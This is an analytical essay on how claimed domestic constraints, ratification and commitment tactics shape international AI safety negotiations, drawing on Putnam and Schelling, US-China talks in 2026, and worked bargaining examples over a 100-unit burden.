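# Claimed Domestic Constraints and Strategic Delegation in AI Safety Negotiations

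## International AI talks and the approval they need at home

During the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, the American Secretary of State told the Panamanians several times that any new treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. President Carter wrote to Omar Torrijos, Panama's leader, that further American concessions would put Senate approval at serious risk. The political scientist Putnam (1988) cites both warnings in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* to show how American negotiators exploit the difficulty of getting a treaty through the Senate.

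The Panamanians could check only part of what the warnings claimed. They could look up that the US Constitution requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate for a treaty, or 67 of 100 senators. But no outsider could look up how many senators would vote for a particular text, whether one more concession would lose the 67th vote, or how hard Carter would fight to keep it. In 1978 the Senate approved the canal treaties by 68 votes to 32. This result is consistent with the warnings but doesn't prove them, because the Senate never voted on the more generous text that Panama did not get.

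A claimed constraint is a statement like Carter's, in which a negotiator says that opposition at home rules out a concession, whether or not it does. Diplomats make such claims in talks on trade, climate and arms, and governments have now begun to negotiate about AI safety. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Commitments that go much further will need the consent of people outside the talks, such as legislators, ministries, armed forces and the companies that own the models and data centres. Their opposition may be real, but it is also convenient for a negotiator to mention.

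### Ratification and win-sets

Putnam divides a negotiation into two levels. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side decides separately, at home, whether to accept it. Putnam concedes that real talks are messier, because negotiators sound out opinion at home before they start, and the expectation of rejection can end the talks before anyone votes. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted their arms-for-hostages deal in the 1980s, but it collapsed once it became public, without a formal decision by anyone.

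Putnam calls the Level II decision ratification, and he uses the word much more broadly than lawyers do. It covers any decision at home, formal or informal, that an international agreement needs in order to take effect. A Senate vote counts, and so does the choice of trade unions in an indebted country to go along with an austerity programme their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund. If the unions withhold their cooperation, ratification has failed. The country does not have to be a democracy. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty. An agreement's ratifiers are the people and bodies whose consent it needs, so an AI company can be one without casting a vote. China has ratifiers as well, though outsiders see less of them.

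Both countries have to approve the same text, so an amendment at home reopens the talks abroad. Ratifiers in effect face a yes-or-no choice. Rejecting the text leaves them with the no-agreement outcome, which is whatever each side expects to happen if the talks fail, so they judge the text against that rather than against the one they would have written. Putnam quotes Congresswoman Lynn Martin, who disliked parts of a 1986 tax bill but supported it because the alternative was no tax reform at all.

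A country's win-set is the set of all agreements that would pass at home in a yes-or-no decision. It is large when ratifiers dread having no agreement, because they will accept a wide range of terms, and small when they are comfortable with things as they are.

Putnam concludes that larger win-sets make agreement more likely, because a successful agreement has to lie inside both sides' win-sets. He also concludes that the side with the smaller win-set tends to get better terms.

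Suppose two governments are bargaining over how soon each must tell the other about a serious AI accident. Country A wants to hear quickly, and its ratifiers will accept any deadline up to 10 days. Country B's companies want time to investigate first, and its ratifiers will accept any deadline of 3 days or longer. Every deadline from 3 to 10 days could pass in both countries, and negotiators who split the difference would settle on 6.5. Now B's legislature stiffens and refuses anything shorter than 7 days. The range shrinks to between 7 and 10 days, the midpoint moves to 8.5, and B has done better out of having a more difficult legislature. If the legislature holds out for 12 days, however, no deadline can pass in both countries and B gets nothing. (Real negotiators need not split the difference. The argument only requires that the range narrow in B's favour.)

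Putnam states the second result in terms of the *perceived* win-set, so country B's negotiator would gain just as much if A merely believed that B's legislature was difficult. Putnam quotes an experienced British diplomat who called complaints about one's domestic constraints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". If nearly every negotiator makes this complaint, the listener learns very little from it. The economist Thomas Schelling had described decades earlier how negotiators gain by visibly giving up the freedom to concede. Putnam notes that the other side can respond by insisting that a negotiator secure some negotiating room at home before the talks open.

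The second result describes a tendency, other things being equal, and Putnam supports it more with illustrations than with tests. For example, he argues that a debtor government that is weak at home should get better terms from its creditors than a solid one. His examples are Argentina and Mexico, respectively, with a question mark after each leader's name. The danger of a small win-set is easier to document. Before the Falklands war, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but each was rejected in London or Buenos Aires for domestic reasons. Putnam writes that war was almost inevitable once it became clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

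Ratification can also fail after negotiators reach an agreement. Putnam therefore distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a commitment it could have kept, from involuntary defection, in which it fails to deliver because ratification failed. Much of the theory of cooperation lacks this distinction. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing certain imports for tariff purposes, but Congress would not pass it. Japan's Prime Minister Sato could not deliver a promise on textiles that he had made to President Nixon. Neither case need involve bad faith. But a government that simply changes its mind has a strong incentive to blame its legislature, and Putnam warns that the other side may find the two kinds of defection hard to tell apart.

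Involuntary defection also depends on ignorance, because negotiators who knew both win-sets exactly would never sign a deal that was going to fail. A negotiator who pleads constraints at home therefore has the awkward task of also persuading the other side that those constraints won't prevent ratification. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the Americans worked hard to show both that Congress limited what Carter could promise on energy and that he could deliver what he did promise, which was to decontrol domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The Germans and Japanese believed them and carried out their own parts of the bargain first, and Carter later carried out his.

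### What an AI commitment asks for, and of whom

Who has to ratify an AI safety agreement depends on what is in it. Incident notification looks like the most modest kind of agreement. Each government promises to tell the other when an AI system has done something dangerous, such as an autonomous agent breaking into computers in the other country. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in October 2026 that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, then an agreed threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to do it. Much of the burden would therefore fall on companies, which would have to disclose their failures to their own government knowing that a rival power might then learn of them. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive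 information.

Some approaches to testing AI models before release are more burdensome than others. Officials can exchange notes on how to evaluate a new model, which takes some of their time. A binding rule that a model must pass certain tests before release would burden its developer, which could fall weeks behind a competitor and might have to show an unreleased product to outsiders.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Better data and algorithms would continue to improve models under the cap, but it would still mean giving up some of the economic benefits of AI. Finke expects the many private organisations with a stake in frontier development to put substantial effort into getting the limits relaxed. The loss would reach the whole economy, but the developers would feel it first and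 are better placed to object.

A limit is worth little to a rival that cannot check it, so limits come with inspection. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes the inspections in Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited facilities. Data centre owners would face disruption and lose secrecy. Security services might be worse affected. Gan cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country.

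The more an agreement would do for safety, the more people at home must approve it or cooperate with it. Exchanging notes requires little more than a decision by the executive. Inspecting data centres requires cooperation from companies and security agencies, and possibly from a legislature, depending on the agreement's legal form.

### The US–China dialogue

So far the United States and China have stayed close to the kinds of agreement that need little approval at home. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, President Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position. Xi's emphasis was different, and at the White House he called for AI to remain always under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

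The two governments then published separate texts. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both texts announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents. In the American text, the countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI), and the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, they agreed to establish an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026".

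The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI. Two days after the Chinese text appeared, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

These differences are small, and neither text, as quoted, commits anyone to much. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA in October, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He said the United States was ahead in AI and China was close enough to believe it could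 catch up. In Putnam's terms, each side may have a small win-set because it finds the no-agreement outcome, a continued race, tolerable.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the purpose of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. The Treasury released the prepared text, which Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI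 and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and three accounts of what they agreed on AI appeared within two days. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and should keep AI under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's view and reported no new agreement on AI.

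Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that both sides had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Also on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

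Only American officials have described a military agreement or guardrails, and until Beijing confirms them it is hard to say what China has taken on. Their absence from a Chinese summary is not a denial, since official summaries of summits are always selective. The November date passed with a conversation between the two presidents, but none of these reports describes a separate session of the dialogue or a working incident channel. Another Trump–Xi meeting was expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

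None of these reports describes one government telling the other that its legislature, companies or hardliners would block a commitment. In September, Trump said he resisted new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which he presented as his own preference. Two months later he announced guardrails, with no reported vote in Congress. By then he was under pressure over technology outages, and midterm voters in both parties had shown their opposition to unchecked data-centre growth. Opinion at home may have moved him towards an agreement, which would show that ratifiers can enlarge a win-set as well as shrink it.

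### Models with one actor per state

Much of the current analysis of AI agreements leaves out ratifiers. Gan's model, which is otherwise explicit, is a good example. In the model, two countries pause frontier development, each is tempted to resume in secret, and monitoring deters them. The stock of computing power keeps growing during the pause, so each month a secret project could reach the frozen frontier sooner, and deterring it takes more monitoring. The pause can last as long as the necessary monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. With Gan's illustrative numbers, it can last until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out a pause from the start.

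Gan's model represents each country's gain as a single number, and Gan says the paper takes national payoffs as given. A pause could therefore pass the paper's test of whether either country gains and still be blocked at home. The country as a whole might gain from lower risk while its AI companies lost revenue and its security services lost secrecy, and any of them might be able to stop the pause. The model could account for slow decision-making, since it already subtracts the time needed to put a response into effect from the time a country has to react, but it doesn't include a ratifier who refuses approval.

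Finke comes closer to addressing domestic politics, since it notes that a fixed expiry date would give private interests an occasion to lobby over renewal. But the paper reasons mainly about what "signatories" believe and want, and suggests treating the most important nations as rational actors. Its signatories break or leave an agreement because they choose to, and it does not discuss involuntary defection. If each state is treated as a single actor, a claimed domestic constraint can be neither true nor false, because the model includes no domestic actors for the claim to describe.

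Putnam objected to this habit in 1988, arguing that even the executive alone is seldom united and that "the state" should take a plural verb. The American cabinet fit his description in November 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China and Bessent took a harder line, though Bessent told CNBC that everyone was committed to following the president's instructions. Observers of the talks also estimate how tightly domestic politics binds an American president, as the Panamanians had to do. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center told VOA that Congress could complicate China policy through hearings and investigations but that the president's preferences would remain influential. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), judged that the Republicans' midterm losses had not changed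 Trump's basic approach to China.

A model that treats each government as a single actor can miss opportunities for agreement as well as obstacles to it. At Bonn, each of the main governments contained a faction that already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but could not get it through alone. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national output and acted reluctant to the end. Only his closest advisers suspected that he had "let himself be pushed" into something he privately favoured.

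## How a limit at home can win better terms abroad

Putnam's claim that a smaller win-set tends to bring better terms comes from an older argument about bargaining in general. In most negotiations, both parties would prefer any of a range of agreements to none. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that either party would give way within this range if it had to, and each knows this about the other, so nothing in the situation itself determines where they will settle. They settle when one side concedes because it has become convinced that the other won't.

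Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He can announce that $16,000 is his limit, but the seller has little reason to believe him. Schelling advises the buyer to make the statement true by signing an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can read the contract and has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

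The buyer has not lied. He did not need the limit until he wanted a lower price, but it now binds him as firmly as an empty bank account would. This is a self-imposed constraint, a real limit that the person bound by it created or encouraged.

The bet works only if the buyer can't easily get out of it and the seller sees it before making a similar commitment himself. Schelling shows why timing matters by imagining a culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes an offer absolutely binding. Whoever says the words first wins. But if the two parties bargain by post, each may sign a binding letter before receiving the other's, and then no sale is possible.

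### Commitment tactics between governments

Governments can rarely place such bets, but they have other commitment tactics, or ways of visibly giving up the freedom to concede.

A government can limit what it is able to concede by negotiating under instructions from its legislature. Schelling observed that an American administration free to accept the best deal on offer may end up conceding, because its partners believe it would rather concede than leave without a deal. If Congress has fixed the American position by law and clearly won't reconvene in time to change it, the administration cannot concede. A law barring foreign inspectors from American data centres would have this effect on AI talks that had to finish within weeks, but much less if Congress could amend it in that time.

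A public pledge can have the same effect. Leaders announce a position and rally public opinion behind it, so that any retreat will bring a charge of appeasement. Schelling compares this to union officials who expect an offer of $1.60 but persuade their members that the company can afford $2. The members may then throw out any official who settles for much less, and the officials can no longer call off a strike that they made likely. The tactic works only if the public can compare the opening demand with the result. A government with no comparable public can therefore protect itself by insisting on confidential talks, and two governments that both fear deadlock may agree on secrecy.

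The third tactic is to send an agent with limited authority. If a company's directors have authorised their agent to pay $16,000 and can't meet again for months, the agent has no way to offer more. (A government can also send someone whose preferences differ from its own, which works through the delegate's wishes rather than through the instructions.)

The other side can undo all of these tactics. In the house sale, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. The third party should accept, because he collects nothing if the buyer keeps to $16,000. Similarly, a foreign government that hears that an industry is blocking an agreement can look for something to offer the industry. A constraint is therefore strongest when the other side can't bargain with the people who impose it.

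The other side can also dispute what the commitment meant. If a leader has promised to accept only "proportionate" contributions, the other side can argue that the word has several meanings and that the new offer satisfies one of them. Schelling adds that this may help a negotiator who has decided to give way, because he needs a way to say he kept his word. In Schelling's view, the other side should help him find one rather than claim a victory.

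Schelling warned that all these tactics risk stalemate. A negotiator may adopt an immovable position that the other side cannot accept, or both sides may become immovable at once. Schelling also noted that not everyone is equally able to make commitments, and that democratic and totalitarian governments may differ in their ability to bind themselves through public opinion. An American negotiator can point to published votes and polls, while a Chinese negotiator who faces equally firm domestic opposition has less public evidence of it.

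### A worked example with 100 units of burden

Suppose two states have agreed on an AI safety programme with a total burden of 100 units, counting inspections, testing, disclosure and forgone computing power. They only have to settle how to divide it. A's leader would carry up to 70 units rather than have no agreement, and B's leader would carry up to 60. Since B will carry at most 60, A must carry at least 40, so A's share will lie between 40 and 70. If they split the gains evenly, A carries 55 units and B carries 45, each 15 fewer than its leader's maximum.

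Now suppose A's legislature will accept at most 50. How much this helps A depends on how the two sides bargain. Economists often use the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the no-agreement outcome. The legislature has ruled out 55, where the product of the leaders' gains is 15 × 15, or 225. Of the remaining shares, 50 has the largest product, 20 × 10, or 200, so the Nash solution is 50. (At 45 the product is 25 × 5, or 125.) If the negotiators instead settle on the midpoint of the remaining range, 40 to 50, A carries only 45.

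The two rules differ more when the limit is 60. Under Nash bargaining, the leaders still choose 55, as they would have without the limit. If they instead split the remaining range, from 40 to 60, A's share falls to 50. Ruling out agreements that nobody was going to choose might reasonably affect the result if the possibility of 65 or 70 had been making 55 look moderate.

A limit of 35 ends the talks, because B would have to carry 65. Under either rule, tightening the limit from 55 towards 40 keeps improving A's terms, but just below 40 A's gain drops to zero. The best limit for A is therefore right next to those that prevent an agreement, and a leader who can influence his own legislature has to guess where it is. Suppose A's leader believes that B would carry 60 and encourages a limit of 42. If B's true maximum is 55, the talks fail because B would have to carry 58, although the two leaders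 had 25 units of gain to share.

B may have a difficult legislature too. If A's legislature will accept at most 50 units and B's at most 45, the limits total 95 and the last 5 units are left uncovered. Both leaders would sign at 50 each, or at 55 for A and 45 for B, but neither agreement could pass in both countries. Milder limits may cancel out. With limits of 57 for A and 47 for B, A's share must lie between 53 and 57, and both rules give 55, as they did without limits.

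### What formal models add

The Schelling conjecture is the claim that a negotiator gains better terms by being constrained at home. Political scientists have tested it in a series of mathematical models, and Keisuke Iida's 1996 model is one of the closest to the 100-unit example. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, describes it as a game in which two countries divide a dollar and each ratifier insists on a minimum national share, so the outcome depends on the median ratifier's minimum. In the 100-unit example, the legislature's limit of 50 would be the median legislator's limit. If ratification needed two-thirds of the votes, a tougher legislator would be decisive and the limit would be lower.

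Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, found that the conjecture that a limit at home can win better terms abroad holds only when the legislature is not too hawkish. They also found that it is less reliable when an election is coming and the executive can't predict exactly what the legislature will want. As divisions within the government grow, ratification is more likely to fail and the executive has less influence over the foreign country.

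The 100-unit example shows how uncertainty about a legislature's limit can reduce a leader's expected gain. Suppose the leaders must sign before an election in A, after which the legislature is equally likely to accept up to 55 or only up to 41. A text at 41 is sure to pass, but it gives A's leader a gain of 29 and B's leader a gain of 1. A text at 55 passes half the time, so each leader can expect a gain of 7.5. Nash bargaining selects the text with the larger product of expected gains, which is 55, since 7.5 × 7.5 is about 56 and 29 × 1 is 29. Without a legislature, A's leader would have gained 15 for certain, so the legislature halves his expected gain even though its limit is genuine and may turn out to be very strict.

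Voters can have a similar effect without ratifying anything. Humphreys describes a model by Hayes and Smith in which a negotiator can warn that a bad deal would lead voters to replace him with someone more hawkish. The warning can win better terms, though a strong rival at home may also hurt the negotiator. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) shows another danger: if voters choose candidates by what they expect them to do next, hawks' bargaining advantage can lead them to reject deals that would benefit both countries. In extreme cases, hawks accept worse deals than doves would.

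Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, objected to how Milner and Rosendorff modeled the bargaining itself. They applied the Nash solution to two sides choosing a point on a line. Butler argued that some compromise should be expected in such talks, and that the Nash solution rules it out if each leader's satisfaction falls by the same amount with every unit of distance from what he wants. He found more compromise when he used curved utilities, and still more with other bargaining solutions.

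The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is one of these. It gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. With A's limit at 50, A's leader could gain at most 30 and B's leader at most 10, so under this solution A's leader gains three times as much as B's, and A carries 47.5.

| Most that A's legislature will accept | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | Midpoint of the remaining range |
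|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 60 | 55 | 52 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 45 |
| 35 | No deal | No deal | No deal |

The disagreement about rules affects how large the advantage is and whether a loose limit brings any advantage, but not the deadlock in the last row.

Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, modelled Schelling's tactics directly. Two bargainers announce demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each bargainer either sticks to his demand or backs down, and backing down carries a penalty that grows with the amount conceded. If both stick, they try again in the next period. When the penalties are very high and the bargainers avoid plans that they would both want to renegotiate, they agree at once and divide the gains in a fixed proportion, which depends on their patience and on the penalty each faces for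 backing down. If the proportion were two to one in favour of A's leader, A would carry 50 units, the same as under Nash bargaining with a legislative limit.

The model also shows why an extreme demand can be self-defeating: it can strengthen the other side's commitment. Suppose a leader suffers one unit of embarrassment for each unit conceded, and B's leader has demanded that A carry 55. If A has offered to carry 50, B's leader can back down by 5 units and still come out 5 ahead, since his gain of 10 exceeds the penalty of 5. If A has offered only 45, backing down would bring a gain of 5 and a penalty of 10, so B's leader would prefer no agreement.

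Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, noted that most earlier models allowed only one side to be constrained. When both sides are constrained and each knows the other's situation, a highly constrained negotiator whose opponent has a low or medium constraint does better than if neither side were constrained, and the opponent does worse. When the negotiators lack some of this information, the result can be the reverse of the Schelling conjecture. They may also agree so late that both do worse than they would have without constraints.

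Whether a constraint benefits a leader also depends on whom he is trying to please. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, found that a nationally elected president benefits from being constrained. Humphreys explains that the president in this model benefits from everything the country wins, whereas a parliamentary leader benefits from what reaches his local constituency, and a constraint can harm him. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, shows that a negotiator's decision to give an agent a veto depends on what the foreign country knows and how closely the agent's preferences match the negotiator's own.

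### Ratifiers who can wait for a better offer

In the example so far, the legislature matters because it would rather have no agreement than let A carry more than 50. If it preferred every agreement to the status quo, it would be irrelevant in Putnam's account, since it would approve anything. Humphreys disputes this because rejecting a trade agreement or a peace settlement often reopens the talks, so ratifiers can compare the text before them with the next one they are likely to get.

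In his model, negotiators for two sides, A and B, take turns making offers. An accepted offer goes to a ratifier. If the ratifier refuses it, the status quo continues for another round and the negotiator who accepted it makes the next offer. Everyone, including the ratifier, prefers any agreement to none, and prefers it sooner. But a ratifier who likes A's likely offer much better than B's does better to refuse B's and wait for A's turn. B's negotiator foresees this and improves the offer in advance, so the ratifier never has to reject anything.

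The strength of this effect depends on patience. Suppose each round of delay takes 10 percent off the value of an agreement for both leaders but only 1 percent for A's legislature. When B makes the offer and there is no legislature, A carries 55.8 units, slightly more than 55 because the side that makes the offer has a small advantage. If a legislature shares even a tiny part of A's gain, A's burden falls to 42.8 units under Humphreys's formula. B's negotiator then has to bargain as if directly with the legislature, which loses far less from delay than A's leader does. If the legislature is no more patient than A's leader, it has no effect.

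The legislature also has no effect if it shares none of the gain, because it would get nothing from holding out. Humphreys argues that this special case misled earlier modellers, who often assumed that each player cares only about its own share. Even a ratifier with a very small stake in the national result can have a large effect.

This makes a claimed constraint harder to interpret. A's negotiator may truthfully say that the legislature will reject 55, even though the legislators would prefer 55 to no agreement. They would reject it only because they expected a better offer to follow, and they would accept it if B could credibly make it a final offer. A genuine constraint would defeat the agreement even if the leader tried in good faith to pass it. The legislators' opposition does not meet that standard, but B can still lose 13 units because of it.

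### When the burden buys a shared benefit

The states accept the cost of 100 units because they expect a benefit. If that benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, both states get it no matter which one pays. Schelling gives an example with two homeowners. A drainage ditch that would protect both houses costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each owner. Neither would dig it alone, but it is worth $1,600 to them together, so they can be expected to share the cost. The safety programme has the same structure, since it costs 100 and is worth 70 to A's leader and 60 to B's.

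Sharing becomes harder if one party has to do the whole job. Schelling's example is a scout troop that needs a single scoutmaster for 10 hours a week, but each neighbour thinks the troop is worth only 8 hours of his time. Unless the others can compensate the volunteer, perhaps by doing his gardening, there may be no troop. Some AI commitments could resemble this. Only the country with the most advanced model can delay releasing it, so the other country would have to give something else in return.

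The country that wants a benefit more may end up paying for all of it. Schelling supposes two projects that cost 3 each and are each worth 4 to one party and 2 to the other. If the projects are handled separately, the first party pays for both, because the second would never pay 3 for something worth 2. If the first party can link the projects and credibly threaten to drop both, the second will pay for one, because it then pays 3 and gets benefits worth 4. A legislature that doubts the danger from AI might therefore shift the burden to another country without anyone claiming a domestic limit, as long as that country is worried enough to act on its own.

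A shared benefit can also help the parties break a deadlock. In the case where the legislatures accept 50 and 45, the talks failed because the programme needed exactly 100 units. If a programme of 95 units brought 95 percent of the benefit, it would be worth 66.5 to A's leader and 57 to B's, so they would gain 16.5 and 12 instead of nothing. This works only if a small cut to the programme causes only a small loss of safety. Slightly fewer inspections might make little difference, but exempting a single large data centre could make a limit on training worthless.

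Humphreys's results also apply to agreements that cover several issues. In his model, a negotiator gains from a ratifier who is extreme on the issue that divides the two negotiators, and loses from a ratifier who disagrees with him on an issue where the negotiators agree. Suppose both leaders want strict testing and disagree only about who pays. A legislature in A that objects to the cost helps A's leader. If the legislature instead objects to strict testing, B's negotiator can win its votes by weakening the tests, which leaves A's leader with weaker tests than he wanted and no better terms on who pays.

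### When delay is dangerous

A leader who holds out for better terms stands to gain alone, but others share the risk. Assume that each round of talks carries a one-in-ten risk of a disaster that destroys everything the agreement was worth, and that A's leader could settle today at 55 for a gain of 15. He expects B to accept 50 eventually, which would bring him 20. After two rounds of waiting, the expected value of that 20 is 16.2, still more than 15, but after three rounds it is 14.6. He therefore has reason to hold out for up to two rounds. But waiting two rounds reduces the two leaders' combined expected gain from 30 to 24.3, and this calculation leaves out every other country exposed to the same disaster.

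Danger could also make negotiators more careful. In a bargaining model by the economist Rasmusen, the side with the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less incentive to be tough, which pulls the two sides towards an even split. But this requires both sides to recognise what they would lose in a breakdown, and people disagree widely about the risks of AI.

That disagreement can itself give A bargaining power. In the example of the patient legislature, the discounts of 10 percent and 1 percent could represent beliefs about the chance of disaster in each round, with the leaders putting it at one in ten and A's legislators at one in a hundred. The legislators would then be patient because they are sceptical of the danger, and their scepticism would reduce A's share from 55.8 to 42.8. If they came to share the leaders' estimate, A would lose this advantage, so B's government might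 do better to persuade them of the risk than to improve its offer. This follows from Humphreys's formula, but he did not apply it to catastrophic risk, and the legislators' real beliefs would be hard to establish.

The main exception that Humphreys found to the Schelling conjecture arises when the negotiators are extremely impatient and want similar enough things that each would accept the other's favourite offer rather than wait. In his example, they lose 60 percent of an agreement's value with each round of delay, and the ratifier loses 1 percent. Without the ratifier, one negotiator proposes his own ideal outcome and the other accepts it at once, for payoffs of 10 and 9. The ratifier would refuse this offer and wait, so the proposer has to change it. He gives up as little as he can by conceding to the ratifier on an issue that matters more to the other negotiator than to himself. The payoffs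 fall to 9.7 and 8.3. Two leaders who urgently wanted an AI agreement could both end up worse off in this way if their ratifier was in no hurry.

If the two sides' commitments conflict, both want a way out. Schelling observed that they may still fail to agree on one, because each leads to different terms. With limits of 50 and 45, A's legislature could move to 55, B's could move to 50, or the programme could shrink to 95 units. Each leader would like the other's legislature to move, and at a one-in-ten risk per round, each round they spend arguing reduces what they still expect to gain by a tenth.

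## Telling a genuine constraint from a bargaining claim

In the 100-unit example, A's negotiator might tell B that his legislature will not let A carry more than 50 units. He might say this in any of several situations, and B should not respond the same way in all of them.

The constraint may be genuine. It may also be self-imposed, if the legislature had no firm view until A's leader campaigned against carrying more than 50 units. It is exaggerated if the legislature would refuse 70 units but accept 60, and invented if the legislature would accept anything the leader signed. A leader uses an exaggerated or invented constraint as a bargaining posture, to gain better terms or excuse a refusal. A's leader may also oppose the agreement himself and find it convenient to blame the legislature.

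| What lies behind the claim | True position in A | Result if B insists on 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine constraint | The legislature refuses anything above 50 | No deal |
| Exaggerated constraint | The legislature would accept 60 | Deal |
| Invented constraint | The legislature would accept whatever the leader signs | Deal |
| Self-imposed constraint | The leader's campaign has turned the legislature against anything above 50 | No deal |
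| Cover for the leader's own opposition | The legislature would accept 60, but the leader won't carry more than 35 | No deal, and none at 50 either |

A leader who limits his own options by stirring up domestic opposition may not be able to calm it down again, though B might argue that he can. Putnam points out that leaders who rally their constituents to look firm abroad may change attitudes irreversibly and then be unable to pass a compromise. Whether a limit is self-imposed matters more for later negotiations than for the current one, because a government that gives way to every self-imposed limit encourages others to create them.

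A leader's own opposition can defeat an agreement that would pass at home. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and Senate in 1919 favoured ratifying the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France could accept. President Woodrow Wilson refused, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." Wilson was open about his opposition, but if he had blamed the Senate instead, his counterparts might have made needless concessions to win over senators who were already willing to vote for the treaty.

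### Helmut Schmidt's reluctance at Bonn

At the Bonn summit of 1978, Helmut Schmidt concealed his support for the stimulus that West Germany's allies wanted. With an election due in 1980, officials in his office and the Economics Ministry had argued privately that a stimulus would be good for the country, as had people in his Social Democratic party and the trade unions. But they had little hope of overcoming opposition from the Finance Ministry, the Free Democrats in the governing coalition, business, and the banks, especially the leaders of the Bundesbank, the central bank.

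According to Putnam, Schmidt would have found it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to enact the stimulus on his own. The summit gave him a package deal to defend, in which the Americans and the Japanese also made promises.

The opposition in West Germany was real, but the chancellor was only pretending to be reluctant. If the Americans had sympathised with his difficulties and dropped their demand, they would have removed the pressure he needed. Most American officials did not understand his domestic strategy, but they kept pressing him, which turned out to be the right policy. Some American negotiators likewise occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder to cut its oil imports.

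A reluctant leader may not always want more pressure. Putnam expects foreign pressure to cause a backlash more often when it comes from an adversary than from an ally, and the governments at Bonn were allies. His account also depends on a judgement about Schmidt's private motives, which an outsider in 1978 would have had to guess.

### Why the statement alone proves little

Suppose B can make one final offer, which A's leader must take or leave. If B believes in the limit, it asks A to carry 50. If B doesn't, it asks A to carry 70, the most that A's leader would accept. (He gains nothing at 70, so assume that he accepts when he has nothing to lose.)

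A leader without a limit who convinces B that he has one will carry 50 units instead of 70, so he gains 20. A leader with a real limit who convinces B gets an agreement at 50 instead of no agreement, and since he would have carried up to 70, he also gains 20. Both leaders have the same reason to say that their legislature won't accept more than 50, and neither loses anything by saying it.

Economists call such statements cheap talk. The difficulty exists in almost any negotiation between governments. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) observes that states typically don't know the least that the other side would accept, which leaves room for bluffing. He also argues that states bargain harder over agreements they expect to last, because they will live with the terms for longer. If a successful bluff would save A 20 units every year for ten years, it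 would be worth far more than 20 units, so evidence strong enough to rule out bluffing over a one-year agreement might not be enough.

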